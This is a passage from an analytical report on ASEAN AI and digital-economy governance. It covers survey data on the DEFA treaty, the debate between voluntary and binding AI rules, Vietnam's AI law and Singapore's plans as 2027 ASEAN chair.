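| Answer | 2025, ten members | 2026, eleven members | 2026, same ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit | 37.3% | 44.8% | about 42.9% |
| Limited impact | 17.4% | 21.0% | about 22.2% |
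| Never heard of DEFA | 11.9% | 5.6% | at most 6.2% |

On this basis, optimism rose by 5.6 points and doubt by 4.8, almost as much. One small country can make this much difference because all eleven countries count equally in the regional average and its answers were very different from the others'. The averages imply that about 64 per cent of Timorese respondents expected a large benefit, compared with an average of 43 per cent in the other ten countries, and that about 9 per cent expected a limited impact, compared with 22 per cent.

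The Timorese sample also has an unusually high share of government employees, 53.7 per cent compared with 11.9 per cent in the Indonesian sample, and they answered within months of their country's entry into ASEAN. Even a random sample of 67 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. These answers are therefore weak evidence of what Timor-Leste as a whole expects.

The fall in the share of respondents who had never heard of DEFA is more reliable. Timor-Leste's responses cannot explain it, since even if every Timorese respondent knew of the treaty, the figure for the other ten countries would be no higher than 6.2 per cent. The fall also accounts for some of the other changes, because people who learn about a treaty can form opinions on it. Among respondents in the same ten countries who had heard of DEFA, the share expecting a large benefit rose from about 42 per cent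 to at most 46 per cent, and the share expecting a limited impact rose from about 20 per cent to between 23 and 24 per cent. DEFA became better known over the year, but it is doubtful that it became much more popular among those who knew of it.

The respondents are a well-informed group. Most have a university degree, and the Centre had already removed people who knew little about ASEAN, so the share of all Southeast Asians who have never heard of DEFA is surely far higher than 5.6 per cent. Some of the change between the years may also come from differences in who answered. The respondents were judging a treaty that nobody outside the negotiations could read, while officials were still arguing over several of its articles. Their answers are useful evidence of how much goodwill DEFA has among people who may have to carry it out or advise those who will, but not of whether it will increase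 trade.

### What stands in the way

Another question asked what holds back deeper economic integration in ASEAN:

- 30.2 per cent chose the member states' own capacity to carry out what they agree.
- 30.1 per cent chose the differences in economic development between them.
- 27.5 per cent chose geopolitical pressures.
- 12.1 per cent chose a lack of political will.

The first two answers concern conditions inside the member states and together account for 60 per cent of responses. Presenting the survey on 7 April 2026, Lin said the results pointed to a growing awareness of ASEAN's internal limitations, "whether in implementing plans or addressing development disparities", according to The Nation's *ASEAN criticised as too slow in Thai-Cambodia border crisis*. She was speaking about ASEAN in general, but both problems apply to DEFA. Gan expects the treaty to be hard to carry out because members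 differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulation and business readiness.

The low figure for political will is more surprising, because Lin and her co-authors stressed governments' will to act when they wrote about ASEAN's security plan in 2025. One possible explanation is that a fifth of the respondents work for governments, and officials may be more willing to report a staff shortage than a minister's lack of interest. Capacity and political will are also hard to separate. A country may have too few data-protection specialists because it is poor or because its government has never made hiring them a priority. If respondents are right that capacity is the bigger obstacle, training and money would do more for DEFA than another declaration by ASEAN's leaders.

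## Consensus and voluntary rules as a way to govern AI

Lin has written more about whether ASEAN can carry out its decisions than about what it should decide. She set out her view in three co-authored commentaries in 2026, only one of which mentions AI.

### Lin on consensus and delivery

Lin, Fong and Martinus (2026) argue in *ASEAN's Collective Resilience Agenda* that ASEAN has plenty of declarations and mechanisms but coordinates slowly and follows through poorly. They wrote in May, when fighting in the Middle East threatened oil, shipping and food supplies at the same time. ASEAN's foreign, economic, energy and agriculture ministers responded actively but did not always coordinate with one another.

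Their main evidence is the petroleum security agreement, which some members had still not ratified. Even a ratified agreement would be hard to use when every member faces the same shortage. The Philippines gets 95 per cent of its imported crude oil from the Persian Gulf, but it and its neighbours had so far sought extra supplies from countries outside ASEAN, such as Russia. The three authors also recall that governments put their own countries first during Covid-19 and many of the region's joint efforts fell short.

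They support a proposed crisis protocol for foreign ministers, with clear triggers for consulting other ministries. If a war kept disrupting oil shipments, for example, officials could meet online at short notice, compare their reserves and recommend temporary trade measures. This would speed up ASEAN's work without replacing consensus with voting.

Huynh and colleagues, with Lin as second author, made a similar argument about diplomacy in July. The American and Chinese foreign ministers were able to hold long talks at that month's ASEAN foreign ministers' meetings. But China and the Philippines clashed at one disputed shoal the day before the meetings opened and had a standoff at another during them. Huynh and colleagues conclude that ASEAN can bring great powers together but cannot change what they do at sea. They are more positive about electricity, where small clusters of members have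 had some success linking their grids. A grid for the whole region still needs financing and compatible regulations.

Neither commentary discusses digital rules directly, though the May piece mentions undersea cables and maritime cybersecurity, so applying the argument to AI is an inference. Suppose an update to a widely used AI model made banks in five ASEAN countries reject good loan applicants. Central banks, digital ministries and consumer agencies would each know only part of what had happened, which is the coordination problem that Lin and her co-authors describe. But the comparison with oil only partly holds, because a government gives up much less by warning a neighbour about a faulty model than by giving away oil in a shortage. Cooperation on AI incidents could well be easier than cooperation on energy, if officials set up a way to share warnings before an incident occurs.

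### Smaller coalitions

In the third commentary, Lin and Martinus suggest that countries that agree on an issue can work on it in smaller groups, often with partners outside the region. They stress that such groups complement ASEAN rather than replace it. Their examples include a trade partnership that Singapore founded with the United Arab Emirates, New Zealand and Switzerland, and a group of ASEAN countries, Japan and Australia that works on cutting carbon emissions.

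They also see this approach emerging in digital governance, and give the Hiroshima AI Process as an example. This Japanese-led initiative began in the G7 group of rich democracies and produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. This brief passage is the only place in the three commentaries where Lin applies her thinking to AI.

Lin and Martinus say that small coalitions coordinate faster and build trust and technical skills. However, they cite no results from the Hiroshima process, and its code is voluntary too. A smaller group may agree sooner, but that does not give it the power to enforce its agreements.

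Asked how ASEAN should become more resilient and show its relevance, only 18.2 per cent of respondents to the Centre's 2026 survey chose working with strategic partners and joining more small groupings, according to the report by Lin and colleagues. More wanted ASEAN to settle its differences over issues such as Myanmar (29.9 per cent) or to increase trade within the region (28.5 per cent).

Support for small groupings was highest in Indonesia, at 29.7 per cent, and lowest in Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, at 11 to 12 per cent. Support may be low in these three countries because a coalition on a subject like AI would probably start with the better-prepared members and leave them out. The survey did not cover respondents' reasons.

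### The survey's top concern about ASEAN

In the survey, 34.7 per cent of respondents said their top concern about ASEAN was that it is slow and ineffective. Lin and her co-authors cited this finding in May as evidence of a credibility problem. Nearly as many respondents, 32.2 per cent, were most concerned that ASEAN is becoming an arena for competition between major powers.

The gap is wider without Timor-Leste, whose respondents worried far more about the major powers. In the other ten countries, an average of 36.7 per cent chose slowness and 29.9 per cent chose major-power competition. These figures barely changed from 2025, when they were 35.0 and 29.8 per cent.

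The finding is weak evidence about consensus itself because the full answer combined complaints that ASEAN is slow, ineffective, unable to cope with change and becoming irrelevant. A respondent could have chosen it because of the need for unanimity, the small Secretariat or members' failure to ratify agreements. The question was also about ASEAN in general, so the result does not measure views of its AI policy.

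### The case for voluntary rules

In an essay in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, edited by Nachiappan (2026), Jose Miguelito Enriquez gives three reasons for ASEAN's preference for voluntary AI rules. Officials can update voluntary guidance more easily than binding rules as the technology changes. Members also have very different capacities, and the six largest economies account for nearly 98 per cent of the region's digital economy. Finally, a binding rule may achieve little in a country that cannot enforce it.

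ASEAN's record supports the first reason. It extended its AI Guide to generative AI within a year, while DEFA took more than two and a half years to negotiate. Lawmakers who move early can also pass rules before the technical details are settled. The EU has postponed deadlines under its AI law because the standards that companies need to show compliance are not ready, as Kashyap (2026) notes in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*.

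A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that voluntary rules let all of ASEAN's members take part, even though they have little in common politically or economically. It also warns that this approach may be only a stopgap and could become insignificant without follow-through.

### The case for binding rules

Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, accepts that voluntary rules suit countries that are still catching up, but argues that states should move to binding ones once they have the necessary skills and institutions. Otherwise, bad actors can exploit gaps in the law, as they already do by using deepfakes to influence elections. Trajano wants Singapore to go first because it has the capacity and already enforces a binding cybersecurity law. If it holds back, it could set a bad example for the region.

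Han-Wei Liu, a law scholar at Singapore Management University, argues that having an AI law is not a reliable measure of how well a country can govern AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). Singapore has capable regulators and many existing laws, which may be enough to control AI risks credibly.

Singapore's monetary authority, for example, has published good practices for banks that use AI. As Kashyap explains, it cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but it licenses and inspects banks and can examine a careless one more closely. The guidance works because the authority already has power over the banks. It has no such power over a foreign developer of deepfake software, so Trajano's argument is stronger there.

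Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned the chatbot Grok because people used it to make deepfakes, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* (September 2026). They did not need a regional treaty to act, which counts in favour of ASEAN's flexible approach. But each ban applied in only one country, and a fake video can spread across the region.

The same commentary proposes making AI rules binding by tying them to trade. A country would have to apply the agreed rules to keep its access to partners' markets. Its model is the digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia, which combines cooperation on AI with binding provisions on data flows. Enriquez's point about enforcement is a serious objection to this plan. Laos could lose trade because it has too few trained inspectors, even if its government wanted to comply. Because ASEAN decides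 by consensus, a government that foresaw this could block the agreement.

Supporters of voluntary rules also face the problem of enforcement. Enriquez concedes that national ambitions can easily override regional goals, and suggests that ASEAN's working group on AI help keep members' policies in line with those goals. The Lowy Institute's commentary on ASEAN's voluntary approach calls for a regional review mechanism, with funding and technical help for members that are behind. A review without penalties is probably the most that all eleven governments would accept in the near future. It would still be an improvement, because ASEAN does not know how many organisations follow its Guide.

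### Vietnam legislates first

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 10 December 2025 without waiting for the country's neighbours to agree, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law covers the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI. It sorts systems by how much harm they could do and sets stricter requirements, such as testing, documentation and human oversight, for the riskier ones. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new systems under supervision, according to Hogan Lovells' *Vietnam's AI law now in force*.

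Two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Vietnam went ahead, but the law already gave companies until 1 March 2027 to bring the systems they were using into compliance, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. These systems can keep running in the meantime unless they pose serious risks. It is therefore too early to tell whether the law prevents much harm.

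Companies in other ASEAN countries already have to take Vietnam's AI law into account. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam, and some also need an office or an authorised representative there. A Singaporean start-up that sells a high-risk diagnostic tool to a hospital in Hanoi is a foreign provider like any other. Following the ASEAN AI Guide might help it prepare its documents, but would not exempt it from the law. If the start-up ignored the rules, Vietnam's regulator could still hold the hospital responsible for checking the tool, as Kashyap points out.

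Vietnam's example suggests that consensus affects AI regulation less than critics of ASEAN's slowness might expect. The consensus rule limits what members do together, but any of them can pass a strict law at home, and non-interference gives the others little standing to object. The drawback is that companies may have to deal with several sets of rules.

### Different laws above a voluntary floor

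Liu describes the result as a two-level system in which ASEAN's guides provide a voluntary "floor" of shared principles and each country builds its own rules on top. Liu compares Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, and the table adds Indonesia, using Kashyap's account.

| Country | Approach | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Comprehensive AI law | In force, with transition periods until 2027 |
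| Thailand | AI bill | Draft |
| Malaysia | General AI law alongside existing laws for each sector | Bill due in parliament in early 2027 |
| Indonesia | Presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics | Awaiting signature |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks alongside existing laws | In use, with no general AI law |

Liu finds that the four countries agree on principles but differ sharply on which systems their rules cover, how they classify risk and who is liable for harm. None of them has copied the EU's system. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* puts more weight on European influence, describing many of the Vietnamese law's concepts as lifted from the EU's. The two accounts are compatible, since a country can borrow the idea of risk categories and still design its own regulator and penalties.

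Liu takes these differences to mean that ASEAN's approach is working largely as its members intended. That seems right for the four countries in the comparison, which all have rules or are writing them. But calling the Guide a "floor" overstates its force, because it is voluntary and governments are free to do less than it recommends. In Cambodia or Myanmar, which have no data protection law in force, the Guide is closer to a shared vocabulary than to a minimum standard.

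Liu thinks the next task is to make the national systems interoperable rather than identical. For example, Malaysia could accept a test report that a company prepared for Vietnam. This would help small companies most, since they can least afford to repeat the work. They make up about 97 per cent of businesses in ASEAN. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a common form for test reports than on who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

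### Pressure from the United States and China

Aqil (2026) reported in *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* that Southeast Asia is caught between two rival AI initiatives. Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains among allies. The World AI Cooperation Organisation is a Chinese-backed body that Beijing uses to promote its approach to AI governance.

Most governments in the region have tried to benefit from both powers. Indonesia, for example, relies on American companies for cloud services and training, while China's Huawei accounted for nearly 70 per cent of Indonesian operators' core telecommunications infrastructure in 2025, according to a chapter in Nachiappan's volume.

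Liu warns that the rivalry could lead to two meanings of "trustworthy" AI. In ASEAN's guides, trust depends on transparency and human oversight, while in a supply-chain alliance it can depend on which country the technology comes from. A well-tested Chinese model could therefore meet ASEAN's standard but be rejected by the alliance.

Consensus can probably survive this as long as ASEAN sticks to the first meaning. A regional rule against Chinese or American suppliers would almost certainly draw an objection from at least one member that depends on them. Members can therefore continue to agree on how to test AI while each chooses its own suppliers.

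Respondents to the 2026 survey were similarly divided. If ASEAN had to align with one of the two powers, 52.0 per cent would choose China and 48.0 per cent the United States. Asked how ASEAN should respond to pressure from both, 55.2 per cent said it should strengthen its resilience and unity.

### Singapore's plans for 2027

Singapore received the ASEAN chair's gavel on 17 November 2026. Its theme for the year is "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships", and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expects outside pressure to test the bloc's unity (Tham, 2026, *Singapore to prioritise deeper integration and wider partnerships as ASEAN chair*). He also wants a single ASEAN market and closer digital links (CNA, 2026, *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links*).

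Josephine Teo, the digital minister, gave more detail on AI in June. Singapore will invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training for the region, as Baharudin (2026) reported in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. It also wants to ease the flow of data across borders and align ASEAN members' approaches to AI governance. Teo cautioned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", since most countries cannot realistically own everything from chips to applications.

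These plans suit an organisation that works by consensus, because a government can use a toolkit without accepting a new legal duty. They could also narrow the capacity gap. Enriquez gives this gap as a reason for voluntary rules, and Trajano wants countries to close it before they adopt binding ones.

At the global level, Singapore is more willing to consider binding rules. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the country's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September that countries should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. He argued that AI risks cross borders, and the dangers he named included loss of control over autonomous systems and the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction. That week, Singapore also joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international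 oversight of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

One practical reason to treat the two levels differently is that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and an ASEAN treaty would have limited power over those companies. Regional rules can have more influence on how local banks, hospitals and ministries use AI. Still, Balakrishnan's argument about borders also applies to deepfakes and faulty software within Southeast Asia, and Teo's plans do not include a binding regional response to either.

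In the 2026 survey, 31.3 per cent of respondents named Singapore as the ASEAN member that had shown the strongest leadership on regional challenges, more than any other country. But only 12.2 per cent of those who chose Singapore did so for its ability to build consensus, compared with 31.7 per cent of those who chose Indonesia. Singapore's supporters more often cited its economic leadership or technical expertise. Singapore may therefore find it easier to supply good tools than to persuade ten other governments to align their rules.

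Both of Vietnam's compliance deadlines fall in Singapore's year as ASEAN chair, and Malaysia expects to present its AI bill early that year. Singapore could then press both governments to accept the same test reports, before companies have to prepare separate ones for each country.
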